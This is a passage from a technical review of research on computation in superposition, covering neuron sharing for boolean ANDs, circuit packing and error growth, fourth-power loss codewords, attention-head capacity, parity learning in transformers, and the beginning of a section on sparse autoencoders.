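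The improvement doesn't seem to come from more neurons alone, because networks with the same numbers of neurons and non-zero weights that didn't divide the inputs cleanly generally did worse. Interference therefore probably causes at least some of the errors in these small networks. With eight neurons, the benefit stopped growing beyond about 16 clauses.

### Sparse codes or dense weights?

The two learned solutions are more alike than the words "sparse" and "dense" suggest. The networks of Adler and colleagues also have dense weights, about half of them positive, but the set of neurons in each clause's code is limited. In Newgas's network, class A is equivalent to a code because its neurons have positive weights from both features.

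The signs of the output weights also follow the same rule. Newgas's readout has positive weights for neurons whose input weights from the two features have the same sign (A and C), and negative weights for those whose input weights have opposite signs (B1 and B2). In the two-variable networks of Adler and colleagues, neurons with positive output weights likewise have input weights of the same sign for the two variables of a clause, and those with negative output weights tend to have input weights of opposite signs.

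The main difference is whether the first-layer weights match particular pairs, and the tasks give good reasons for it.

| | Newgas | Adler and colleagues, four-variable clauses |
|---|---|---|
| ANDs to compute | All 4,950 pairs of 100 features | 2 to 64 chosen clauses of 32 variables |
| Training labels | The value of every AND | Whether the whole formula is true |
| Output weights per neuron | A separate one for each AND | One |
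| First-layer weights | Unrelated to particular pairs | Matched to the clauses |
| Number of ANDs | About five per neuron | Errors begin at about one per neuron |

A channel gives the features in an AND nearly the same input weights. Channels can't work for universal AND, which pairs every feature with every other, because all features would need the same weights and would be indistinguishable to the network. Adler and Shavit's construction likewise gives an AND its own channel only when its features appear in few other ANDs.

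The readout also affects what the first layer has to learn. Newgas's network can use a neuron as positive evidence for one AND and negative evidence for another, so it doesn't matter that each pair has a different random set of neurons in class A. A neuron with only one output weight has to give the same kind of evidence for every clause it responds to, so the first layer has to learn which variables belong together.

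The loss function may also contribute. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons on 100 graded features. The network learned a sparse code for every feature when they penalised the fourth power of the errors, but not when they used squared error. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Gibson in which a network learned binary codes for reporting which of its graded inputs were active. In both tasks each output depended on only one input, which also makes it easier to give each feature its own code.

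None of these experiments tests the theory's deep circuits, because the networks have only one hidden layer and do not need error correction. Adler and colleagues mixed the inputs with a square random matrix and recovered the codes by multiplying the first-layer weights by that matrix. But the mixed inputs had as many dimensions as features, so the features were not in superposition.

One could distinguish two of the explanations by training Newgas's network on a short list of ANDs that each use different features, while keeping a separate readout for each AND. If channels appeared, training on all pairs would be the main reason for Newgas's dense circuit. If the first-layer weights still ignored the pairs, the separate readouts would be the more likely reason. In that case, channels would offer little advantage in a network whose later layers can read each AND separately.

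## Does the theory extend to computations that are not boolean?

A boolean network can correct errors in its readings because every true value is 0 or 1. When a feature can take any value between 0 and 1, a reading of 0.7 might be correct, or the true value might be 0.6. Networks can still share neurons between real-valued computations, but controlling the errors is harder, especially over several layers.

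### The limits of rounding

A correction layer can't make a real-valued reading reliably more accurate. Suppose a function turned every reading within 0.1 of the true value into one within 0.05 of it. A reading of 0.5 could come from a true value of 0.4 or 0.6, and no single number is within 0.05 of both. The same argument rules out any function that reduces the largest possible error of a single reading. A network could store a value several times and average the copies, but even if their errors are independent, halving the error takes four times as many copies.

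Features with a limited number of levels are an intermediate case. With eleven levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), rounding corrects errors below 0.05, compared with 0.5 for boolean features. Interference falls as 1/√d, where d is the layer's width, so making it ten times smaller requires a layer about a hundred times as wide.

Sparse features are 0 on most inputs, and a network can protect that one value. Shi and colleagues point out that a nonlinear decoder can suppress interference between sparse features, at the cost of shrinking the nonzero values. The shrinking is avoidable if active features never fall below some minimum. For a minimum of 0.4, two ReLU neurons can compute

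1.5·ReLU(z − 0.1) − 0.5·ReLU(z − 0.3),

which is 0 for readings up to 0.1 and leaves readings above 0.3 unchanged. This removes errors of up to 0.1 from absent features, while present features keep theirs.

A single layer can work without error correction. For example, the squaring neurons that make every AND readable also work for real numbers, because the same read-off vector gives the product x_k·x_l whatever the two values are. The errors become a serious problem when later layers compute with the results.

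### Packing small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, replace the logic gates with whole neural networks. They pack T small networks, each with n parameters and its own task, into one large network. On any input, at most k of the small networks are running, and the others receive an input of zero. Bushnaq and Mendel estimate that the large network needs about kTn parameters, apart from logarithmic factors.

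Sparsity therefore applies to tasks instead of features. The values inside a small network can be graded, and most of them can be nonzero at once, as long as few of the networks run at the same time. A pairwise AND is one such network, with two inputs and one neuron.

In the construction, the large network has d neurons in each MLP layer and d dimensions in its residual stream, and each small network has w of both.

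1. Each small network gets a random w-dimensional subspace of the large residual stream, which holds its own residual stream.
2. Each neuron of a small network gets about log d neurons of the large network, which all try to compute the same output.
3. The large network averages over these copies to recover the small neuron's output.
4. It applies the small network's output weights and adds the result to that network's subspace.

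The small networks have more dimensions in total than the large one, so their subspaces overlap. When one small network runs, the others pick up a little of its activity, with a relative size of about √(w/d). Each large neuron contains the input weights of many small neurons, including those of networks that aren't running, so the interference adds up to a total noise of about √(kT·log d)·w/d.

A second source of noise is that running networks share some neurons, which then give wrong outputs. Most copies of each neuron in a small network are unaffected, so their average stays accurate when the large network is wide. The first source therefore sets the limit, which is about d²/(kw²) small networks. Since a layer of the large network has on the order of d² parameters and a layer of a small one has w², this limit corresponds to kTn parameters in total.

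The theory requires the small networks to tolerate some noise at their neurons without a large change in their later activations. A boolean circuit can do this by rounding noisy values back to 0 or 1. Bushnaq and Mendel assume that real-valued circuits also tolerate noise, which leaves the hardest part of the problem, ensuring that they do, to whoever designs the circuit.

### The correction

In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) withdrew the 2024 calculation of how errors pass through several layers, because errors grow too fast in the original construction. The conclusion that capacity depends on the number of parameters still holds, but it needs a different construction.

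The problem comes from the small networks, or circuits, that aren't running. Their activations should be zero, but interference from the running circuits makes them slightly nonzero. The next layer multiplies these activations by the idle circuits' weights, which are still part of the large network, and writes the results to neurons that running circuits also use. Without suppression, each layer multiplies the error by about √(Tw/d), which is more than 1 whenever the circuits need superposition. For T = 5,000 circuits of width w = 10 in a network of width d = 10,000, the factor is 2.2, so an error of 0.05 would exceed 1 after four layers.

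In the new construction, every small neuron has S copies, and no two small neurons share more than one copy. The network also reshuffles the assignment at each layer, so the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that an idle circuit stays at exactly zero when its input contains a little noise. Neurons with a negative bias can stay at zero this way, because a ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input. Noise then gets through only at neurons that a running circuit uses.

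With this change, the error in idle circuits stays at about √(kw/d) in every layer, while the error in running circuits is about √((l − 1)kT)·w/d at layer l ≥ 2. Suppose two of the 5,000 circuits run at a time and the constants are 1. The error in idle circuits is then about 0.045, and the error in running circuits is about 0.1 at layer 2, 0.3 at layer 10 and 0.5 at layer 26. So the network corrects errors around zero, while other errors accumulate, but only as the square root of depth.

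How much superposition helps depends heavily on how many circuits run at once. This network could hold 1,000 circuits if each had its own neurons. If the error at layer 2 must stay below 0.1, superposition raises that to 5,000 when two circuits run at a time, but gives no increase when ten do.

These are typical errors. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that if every circuit must stay accurate on every allowed input, the network can hold at most about d²/(k²w²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors. This requirement raises the number of parameters needed from about kTn to about k²Tn.

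The S copies protect against unlucky overlaps. If an idle circuit shares a neuron with every running circuit, the interference reaches k/S of the signal, so S has to be well above k. But the rule that two small neurons share at most one copy also limits S. In the example with 5,000 circuits, counting pairs of neurons shows that S can be at most 14. A follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, used S = 6 in its experiments because the width and number of circuits did not allow a larger S.

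The largest errors first appear at layer 2 because a designer can arrange the inputs to suit the first layer. Training can do the same, so a network with one hidden layer never has to learn to suppress this noise. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that one-layer networks restricted each circuit to a few neurons only when she added noise to the inputs. These networks used squared error, which she thinks is probably the wrong loss for this purpose.

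### Avoiding the noise

In *Ping pong computation in superposition*, Gibson (2025) doubts any construction that allows noise in intermediate layers, because later layers can amplify the noise by large and unpredictable factors. Gibson's alternative has no error, but it works only when exactly one circuit runs at a time.

The network divides its neurons into blocks as wide as a circuit, and each circuit uses its own pair of blocks. The input arrives in the first block of the pair, along with labels that identify both blocks. The label of the second block adds a large negative bias to all the other blocks in the next layer, so only the second block can have nonzero activations. The layer after that moves the values back to the first block in the same way, and the values keep alternating between the two blocks.

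Each ordered pair of blocks has its own connecting weights, so 100 blocks of ten neurons can hold about 10,000 circuits of width 10. The labels take up to 200 more neurons, which brings each layer to as many as 1.44 million weights, and the circuits use about a million of them. The values inside the circuits can be any real numbers, but the labels that select the blocks are boolean.

In the comments under the post, Gibson and a reader discussed a loophole in this kind of task. The designer chooses how each circuit's input enters the network, so the input could include a binary code for the circuit's weights. A general-purpose emulator could then run any circuit, and the network's parameters would no longer limit the number of circuits. Both saw this as a reason to doubt the setup. The limits on circuits per parameter therefore depend on the input not containing the circuit's weights.

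### A false positive

In 2025 Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network that seemed to apply 100 ReLU functions with only 50 ReLU neurons. They built it to test methods that split a network's weights into meaningful parts. Each of its 100 inputs was usually 0 and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix E assigned each input a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the correct output for each input x was x + ReLU(x).

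The simplest solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an expected squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all features is 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss than this on sparse inputs, which suggested it was sharing neurons between features.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual stream. The 100 random directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so reading the residual stream with the same directions gives EᵀEx instead of x. The neurons have to make up the difference. Their actual target is

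ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − EᵀE.

The matrix M mixes a little of every input into every output. Its entries are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a network directly on this target with different choices of M. With M = 0, it did no better than the simple solution on sparse inputs. With a random M, it beat the simple solution, and the loss fell as the entries of M grew, until they reached a size of about 0.03. They also trained a network with mixing and then continued training it without mixing. The loss went straight back to the simple solution's level, so the mixing had not just helped training find a better solution to the original task.

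The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the space spanned by M's 50 strongest directions. Bhagat and colleagues derived another set of weights from M alone, by factoring it. These also beat the simple solution but didn't match the trained network, which is one reason for the "probably" in the title.

A limit on rank explains why removing M removed the advantage. If feature j alone is active with value 1, the correct output is 1 for feature j and 0 for the rest. The 100 correct outputs therefore form the identity matrix, which has rank 100. Fifty neurons without biases can only produce a matrix of rank at most 50, and any such matrix has a total squared distance of at least 50 from the identity. The simple solution has a distance of exactly 50, so when features are active one at a time, no network of this kind can have a lower squared error, with or without superposition.

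Mixing changes this because the matrix I + M is stronger in some directions than in others, so the neurons can reproduce the strongest 50 directions and leave a smaller error. If M is too large, the extra error on negative inputs outweighs the gain. A rough calculation gives a best size of 0.02 to 0.03 for the entries of M, close to what Bhagat and colleagues measured.

### Training with the fourth power of the error

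Bushnaq concluded that this setup was unlikely to produce computation in superposition and suggested three changes: more discrete labels, a loss that penalises large errors more heavily, or a task with several steps. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried the second by minimising the average fourth power of the error. They kept the 50 neurons and 100 features but removed the residual connection so that M = 0. Each feature was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average.

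When trained on squared error, their network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss by that measure was 28 times lower than that of the simple solution. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly across the features.

The rank argument helps explain the change. Suppose the network treats all features alike and outputs a for an active feature with value 1. The lower bound of Borobia and colleagues then implies an error of about a/10 on each of the other 99 outputs. The sum of the errors' fourth powers is smallest at a = 0.82, where it is about 0.006, compared with an average of 0.5 for the simple solution. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured an average a of 0.81 in the trained network. At a = 0.82 the total squared error is about 0.71, compared with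 0.5 for the simple solution, so the shared solution is worse by that measure.

In the trained network, each feature has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that respond to it. The weights from a feature to these neurons are about 0.34, and its weights to all other neurons are about −0.02. A feature with the value 0.5 produces outputs of about 0.17 in the neurons of its codeword and leaves the others at 0. Membership in a codeword is binary, but the neurons' level of activity represents the feature's value. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords, and two codewords share about 0.5 neurons on average.

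Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codeword identifies the feature by placing the activations that one feature produced on another feature's neurons. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. The largest output always belonged to the feature whose neurons received the activations.

Given the codewords, three numbers describe the network fairly well: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and the overall scale of the readout. Apart from this scale, the readout is the pseudoinverse of the input weights. A network built this way has 1.13 times the loss of the trained one.

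The particular codewords hardly matter. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim generated their own, with five neurons per feature and as little overlap as they could arrange, and got 1.12 times the trained loss. Without the step that reduced overlaps, the loss was between 1.67 and 1.90 times the trained loss. Variation among the weights within codewords explains part of the remaining difference from the trained loss, but they can't fully explain it.

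This is good evidence that training can make real-valued computations share neurons, but weaker evidence for computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation* separates the shortage of neurons from the problem of inputs that are already superposed, and in the main experiment every feature had its own input and output dimension. Putting the features back into 1,000 dimensions gave the same solution, but 1,000 dimensions are more than enough for 100 features.

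Two further experiments did use fewer dimensions than features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the errors were less even, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the mean instead of 3 percent. With 1,000 features in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the standard deviation was 6 percent of the mean. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether these networks used codewords, and they describe the results only as indications of superposition.

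Borobia and colleagues found the same effect of the loss in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. After training with the fourth-power loss, the best linear readout had almost exactly the minimum average interference. After training with squared error, the average squared interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum. They also calculated how many features could be active before some feature became impossible to detect reliably with any linear readout and threshold. This number grew with width from 4.5 to 10.5 under the fourth-power loss and stayed at 1 under squared error.

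However, random feature vectors also come within a fraction of a percent of the minimum interference. On the detection measure, fourth-power training was 42 percent better than an untrained code at the smallest width and only 18 percent better at the largest. This agrees with the result that generated codewords work almost as well as learned ones. Much of the benefit comes from giving every feature a codeword, which training on squared error does not do.

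### Graded inputs and boolean outputs

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, used discrete labels, another of Bushnaq's three changes. The network receives the sum of a few tokens' vectors, each multiplied by a random positive number. The tokens come from a vocabulary much larger than the dimension of the residual stream. The network has to give all the chosen tokens the same probability and every other token zero, so it has to detect which features are active and discard their strengths.

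The trained network appears to work like a Bloom filter, a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Each token has a codeword, which is a set of neurons, as in the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. The hidden layer turns the weighted sum into a signal close to one of two levels: on for neurons in the codeword of at least one active token, and off for the rest. The output for each token depends on how much of its codeword is on. An active token's whole codeword is always on, so the method never misses an active token. An absent token gets a high output only if the codewords of the active tokens cover all of its neurons.

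Such coincidences quickly become rare as the layer gets wider. If ten tokens are active from a vocabulary of 50,000, then with 200 neurons and random codewords of 14 neurons each, about five absent tokens would match by chance. With 500 neurons and codewords of 35, the chance of any match is about one in 200,000.

The trained network's mistakes fit this description. In Gibson's examples, a wrongly included token had all its neurons covered, and tokens with one uncovered neuron received noticeably less probability. Each token's large input weights and large output weights were also on exactly the same neurons. Gibson couldn't fully explain how the outputs for active tokens become so nearly equal, and says there is no evidence that language models use this method.

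The hidden layer partly performs boolean error correction by mapping a range of positive values to almost the same number. This works because the task doesn't depend on strength. The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim has to preserve strength, so it can't do this, and interference remains in its outputs.

### Which results carry over?

The scaling with parameters carries over best to non-boolean computations. The counting argument applies to real-valued circuits, and Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction comes within a factor of about k of the limit for typical errors, if we treat the permitted error as fixed. But reducing the error tenfold reduces the number of circuits that fit in the same network by a factor of a hundred, whereas a boolean circuit gains nothing from errors far below its rounding threshold.

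The need for sparsity also carries over. All these constructions and trained networks rely on most features being at zero or, for real-valued circuits, on most circuits being entirely at zero. Codewords of shared neurons appear in one-layer networks too, both designed and trained.

The deep-circuit theorems have no general counterpart for real values. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, the errors in running circuits keep growing with depth, and Gibson's block construction avoids this only by running one circuit at a time. The trained networks each have a single hidden layer, so they don't settle the question. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn anything like an error-correction layer.

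## What does attention change?

An MLP layer can only combine features that are already in one token's vector. An attention head compares the vectors of different tokens by multiplying numbers from one by numbers from the other. The product of two boolean features is their AND, so some boolean computation can happen before the MLP layer.

### The score as an AND

An attention head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which each turn a token's d-dimensional activation vector into a shorter vector of d_head numbers. Suppose the current token has activations a and an earlier token has activations a′. The earlier token's score is the dot product of its key and the current token's query:

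score = (W_K a′)·(W_Q a) = a′ᵀWa, where W = W_KᵀW_Q.

This is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each of a and a′ when the other is fixed. The softmax function then takes the exponential of every token's score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' values, which are another linear function of their activations.

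Now let W = φ_iφ_jᵀ. The score becomes (φ_i·a′)(φ_j·a). If the feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the score is 1 when the earlier token has feature i and the current token has feature j, and 0 otherwise. In an idealised induction head, feature i is "comes after Will" and feature j is "is Will".

Multiplication doesn't need a threshold, so the score also makes sense for graded features, where it is the product of their strengths.

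### More pairs than dimensions

To look for several pairs, we add their matrices, and the score is then the number of pairs that match. But W has rank at most d_head, and each pair that shares no features with the others adds 1 to the rank. So if the features are perpendicular, a head can exactly check about d_head arbitrary pairs. This is about 64 pairs in GPT-2 small, a language model with d = 768 and d_head = 64.

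Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni argue that a head can check many more than 64 pairs of features if it tolerates some error. They give each feature i a random vector φ_i, add up φ_iφ_jᵀ for every pair on the list to be checked, and project the sum onto a random subspace of d_head dimensions. After scaling by d/d_head, a matching pair scores about 1. Each listed pair that is absent from the input adds a random error of about 1/√(d·d_head), so a list of m′ pairs gives a total error of about √(m′/(d·d_head)). The error stays below the signal until m′ reaches d·d_head, which is 768 × 64 = 49,152 here. The construction also requires that no feature appear in more than about d_head pairs. The argument is heuristic and ignores logarithmic factors.

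But at 49,152 pairs, the noise is as large as the signal. If each token has s active features, the noise is s times larger. The following table gives the number of pairs that fit at different noise levels.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Pairs, one active feature per token | Pairs, five active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49,152 | 1,966 |
| 0.25 | 3,072 | 123 |
| 0.1 | 491 | 20 |

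Shortening the list doesn't remove all of the error. When the earlier token has its half of a pair and the current token has some other feature, the projection alone causes an error of about 1/√d_head, or 0.125.

The softmax determines how much noise is acceptable. To put 99 percent of the weight on a matching token with a score of 1 among 999 others with scores of 0, the head has to multiply the scores by at least 11.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the largest of 999 errors is typically about 0.8, so a false match can score almost as high as a true one. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest error is about 0.3. A head of this size could therefore handle several hundred arbitrary pairs if each token has one relevant feature. With five active features per token, it may handle fewer than the 64 that perpendicular features allow.

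A commenter on the post objected that a head usually only needs to find the highest-scoring token, which can take far fewer dimensions. For example, two dimensions are enough to find earlier copies of the current token. If each vocabulary item has its own point on a circle, the dot product is highest when the items match. This works only if each token is exactly one item, because the sum of two points on the circle no longer identifies either of them. It also needs extreme precision, because with 50,000 items, a neighbouring item's dot product is only about 8 × 10⁻⁹ below the maximum.

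Some lists of feature pairs can be represented by a matrix of lower rank than an arbitrary list of the same length would need. The matrix (φ₁ + φ₂)(φ₃ + φ₄)ᵀ covers four pairs but has rank one. If each of 64 such matrices combines 96 features of the earlier token with 96 of the current one, the head covers d² = 589,824 pairs before the noise equals the signal. The count is this large because the same features recur in many pairs, and the whole list reduces to 64 conditions of the form "any of these features and any of those".

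A head can cover even more pairs if a single rotation takes every feature to its partner, since W only has to approximate that rotation. In the simplest case, the rotation is the identity, and the head gives a high score to tokens that share a feature with the current one. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni suggest that a head could learn this rule one feature at a time, because adding φ_iφ_iᵀ for many random features gives something close to a multiple of the identity. They give the noise as 1/√d, but the projection raises it to about 1/√d_head.

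### Attending where an expression is true

In the constructions above, the head has a fixed list of pairs. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni also describe a head that attends to earlier tokens where a boolean expression is true, with the current token determining the expression. An earlier MLP layer makes every pairwise AND of the features readable at each token. The current token's query supplies the read-off vector for the relevant AND, so the attention score is near 1 where that AND is true and near 0 elsewhere.

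The query can test for other Boolean expressions by using weighted sums of read-off vectors. To find tokens with exactly one of features 1 and 2, it uses r₁ + r₂ − 2r₁₂, where r₁₂ is the read-off vector for their AND. If each reading is within ε of its true value, the score is within 4ε of its own, so ε < 1/8 guarantees that tokens that satisfy the expression score higher than those that don't. The same method works for expressions with up to about log d inputs, and there can be more of these expressions than the model has parameters.

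The size of the key limits the accuracy, because a head with d_head = 64 has to recover every AND from 64 numbers. For the 499,500 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features, the rank limit implies a worst-case error of at least 0.11, even with only two active features. With five active features, ten ANDs are true, and random directions would give an error of about 0.4. A single head of this size therefore can't reliably select any given AND from the full set, although it could from a smaller one. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni speculate that real transformers use this mechanism but give no measurements.

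### How many pairs a head can hold

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) applies the counting argument for MLP layers to attention. The query and key matrices in our example have 98,304 parameters, which at 8 bits each can specify at most about 65,000 arbitrary pairs among 10,000 features. In general, the number of pairs can't grow much faster than d·D_K, where D_K is the total key dimension of all heads in the layer. Adler also gives constructions that come within logarithmic factors of this limit when no feature appears in too many pairs.

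In Adler's design, several small heads hold more pairs than one large head with the same D_K, because each small head handles fewer features and picks up less interference. But by the noise estimate above, one large head would do about as well if it used the random projection of Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni.

Trained single heads did worse, though. In one experiment, Adler used the frozen embeddings of 6,144 GPT-2 tokens and assigned each token a fixed partner. The input contained 16 slots, each the sum of two token embeddings. Given a query token, the model had to find the slot containing its partner and output the other token in that slot. With D_K = 512, models with several heads were almost perfectly accurate, while single-head models reached about 81 percent accuracy or failed completely.

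Adler's claim that the model never needs to attend to more than one position seems doubtful. The slot doesn't mark which of its two tokens is the partner, so the model has to use the query token to rule the partner out. The MLP had only about 16 neurons, too few to store 6,144 partners, but the model could attend to the query token as well, which is easier with a second head. The experiment may therefore overstate how much of the extra heads' benefit comes from reducing interference.

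*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment on heads pushed beyond their exact capacity, with five dimensions and up to ten relevant pairs. Most of a head's directions still corresponded to one feature each. The surplus features mostly shared the weakest direction, where the head could match features from different pairs by mistake. The random construction instead spreads the interference over all pairs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) proposes that language models also spread a single attention operation over several heads.

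### Learning one boolean function of many tokens

Other research trains transformers on boolean functions whose inputs are tokens. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021), Edelman, Goel and colleagues gave a transformer n tokens, each holding one bit, and a label that depended on only k of them. They call such a function sparse because few of its inputs affect the label, though any number of the inputs can be 1.

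In this construction, the attention head gives nearly equal weight to the k relevant tokens and almost none to the rest, and the MLP memorises the function of those k bits. With k = 2, one head and its MLP act as a single logic gate. For a three-way AND, the head can output the average of the three bits, z, and the MLP can compute ReLU(3z − 2). Arbitrary functions of k bits may need on the order of 2ᵏ MLP parameters.

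Edelman and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to learn such functions grows only with log n if the weights stay small. They then trained one-layer transformers on an AND of three unknown inputs. With 300 tokens, about 70 labelled examples were enough. There are 4.5 million possible ANDs and each label provides at most one bit of information, so any method that reliably identifies the right one needs at least 23 examples.

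This experiment provides very little evidence about superposition. Each bit has to be 1 about 79 percent of the time to make half the labels true, so the inputs are dense, with about 238 of the 300 bits equal to 1. The network also uses roughly 100,000 parameters to compute one AND, whereas the query-key construction is meant to fit up to 49,152 ANDs into about the same number of parameters. Edelman and colleagues studied whether a transformer can find the right function from examples. In superposition theory, the functions are given and the question is how many the network can compute at once.

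### Parity

Parity is the XOR of the relevant bits, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. It is much harder to learn than AND. Each relevant bit of an AND is correlated with the label, but when the bits are random, knowing all but one of the relevant bits in a parity doesn't help predict the label. The gradient therefore indicates little about which bits matter. Edelman and colleagues nevertheless found that transformers could learn the parity of three bits among up to 20. The loss stayed at the level of random guessing for a while and then dropped suddenly.

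Parity is difficult to compute partly because of its sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped. For the parity of n bits, this is always n. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer of fixed size has an average sensitivity of at most about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. In such a transformer, each head's output at the last token is a ratio of two sums in which every term depends on one bit. The rest of the computation uses a fixed number of these sums, which keeps the sensitivity low.

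A one-layer transformer of fixed size can't compute parity for inputs of every length, although for any given length a wide enough MLP could compute it from the average of the bits. Two layers are enough, but the known two-layer constructions rely on unusual design choices, such as position encodings that depend on the input length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that avoids these.

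Training may not find such weights, even though they exist. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails at parity once the input is long enough. This is consistent with the result that random MLP layers make every pairwise AND readable, because in that result the read-off vectors are chosen after the weights are drawn. Sensitivity also affects learning from noisy inputs, which is relevant to superposition because interference is a kind of noise. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), transformers learned some boolean functions from noisy bits but not others, and the paper attributes failures to a bias towards functions with low sensitivity.

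### Intermediate steps

Parity is much easier for a model to compute step by step, for instance by writing the running parities: the parity of the first two bits, then of the first three, and so on. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) compares ways of training four-layer transformers. Models trained to write out the steps reached 100 percent accuracy on inputs of 8 to 256 bits but fell to chance when the steps were erased. Models trained only on the final answer reached 66 percent on 8 bits and chance on longer inputs. Of the 18 models that had to answer without written steps but received the running parities as extra training targets, 15 learned the task.

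Several theoretical results suggest that intermediate steps help transformers learn Boolean functions. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies parities of k out of n bits, where k is a constant fraction of n. Without supervision of the intermediate steps, no iterative training method with a polynomial number of samples and queries does better than chance. With a curriculum of log₂k stages, a transformer with log₂k layers can learn these parities, which means six layers for 64 relevant bits. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) breaks functions of k bits into two-input gates and shows that transformers can learn them through either reinforcement learning or supervised training. For the parity of all n bits, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning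 guarantee with intermediate steps than without them.

Apart from these learning results, writing an intermediate result as a token also removes the error in the activations that produced it, much as an error-correction layer does, because a token for 0 or 1 is exact. But each result needs its own token, so this doesn't show that the model could correct many superposed features at once.

In other experiments, the transformer has to infer the function from labelled examples in its input. In *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, Bhattamishra (2026) trained transformers on many functions from the same class and tested them on new ones. The transformers performed almost as well as the best possible learning algorithm on simple classes but close to chance on parities, even though efficient algorithms for learning parities exist.

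### Which part of the network does the computation?

These results suggest using boolean tasks to study computation in a transformer's MLP layers, but attention can sometimes solve the task by itself. Consider two tokens with one bit each, followed by a last token that has to output their XOR. Two heads and a linear readout are enough:

- **Head A** attends strongly to tokens holding a 1, ignores tokens holding a 0, and otherwise attends to a start token. A 1 has ten times the weight of the start token before normalisation. The output is the total weight on 1s.
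- **Head B** always gives the two bits equal weight and outputs their average.

| Number of 1s | Head A | Head B | A − (20/21)B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10/11 | 1/2 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 2 | 20/21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the fourth column by 2.31 gives the XOR exactly. The nonlinearity comes from the softmax, because a second 1 adds little to head A's output. An MLP in this transformer could be linear.

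A grant proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund research projects, describes this problem in practice. An XOR task used to study the MLP of a tiny transformer didn't isolate the MLP, because the softmax is also nonlinear. The proposal gives no measurements, but it suggests three changes to the attention layer, some safer than others.

| Change | Could attention still compute an XOR? |
|---|---|
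| Remove the softmax (linear attention) | Yes, unless the last token is the same on every input and each earlier token holds only one bit |
| Use the same attention weights on every input | No, because attention is then a linear function of the activations |
| Put all the features in one token | No, if there is no other token to attend to |

Removing the softmax is risky because the query, key and value still multiply one another, which is a nonlinear operation. If both bits are in the same token, the product of its key and value can contain their AND. In the third case, adding even a start token would give the softmax more than one token to weight. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector according to its size, is also nonlinear, so an experiment should remove it or fix its scale.

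An experimenter can also leave attention unchanged and test whether the MLP is needed, for example by replacing it with a linear map and retraining the model. If the retrained model still solves the task, the task doesn't require computation in the MLP. For a model that is already trained, the experimenter can check whether a linear readout recovers the answer just before the MLP or only after it.

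A readout has to be taken inside a layer to show whether attention or the MLP computed a feature. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers to update a row of binary cells, where each new value was the XOR of a cell and its two neighbours. Gray withheld the answer for one of the eight possible patterns, and in 8 of 80 runs with short training, the model still got it right. In successful models, the neighbours' bits became partly readable after the first layer, while their XOR became readable only after the second, with 98 percent accuracy. These readouts separate gathering the bits from combining them, but they don't show whether attention or the MLP computed the XOR, because the second layer contains both.

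Even if the MLP clearly computed an XOR, that would be only one function, which isn't enough to test computation in superposition. The simplest test would give a transformer the universal AND task, with fixed attention weights that collect superposed features into one token.

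## Are the features of language models on or off?

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the features and knew their values. In a language model, they have to estimate the features before they can check whether each one is binary, needs only one dimension and is active on few tokens, as the boolean theory assumes. The most common estimation method already assumes the last two properties, so its results are weak evidence for them.

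### How sparse autoencoders estimate features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to reproduce a language model's activations using only a few of its many hidden units. Each hidden unit stands for one feature. For an activation vector a, the strength of feature i and the reconstruction â are

f_i = ReLU(r_i·a + b_i)

â = c + f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + f_mφ_m

Here r_i is a read-off vector, φ_i is a feature vector, and b_i and c are constants. Training chooses them to minimise the squared distance between a and â plus a penalty on the strengths, which keeps most strengths at 0.

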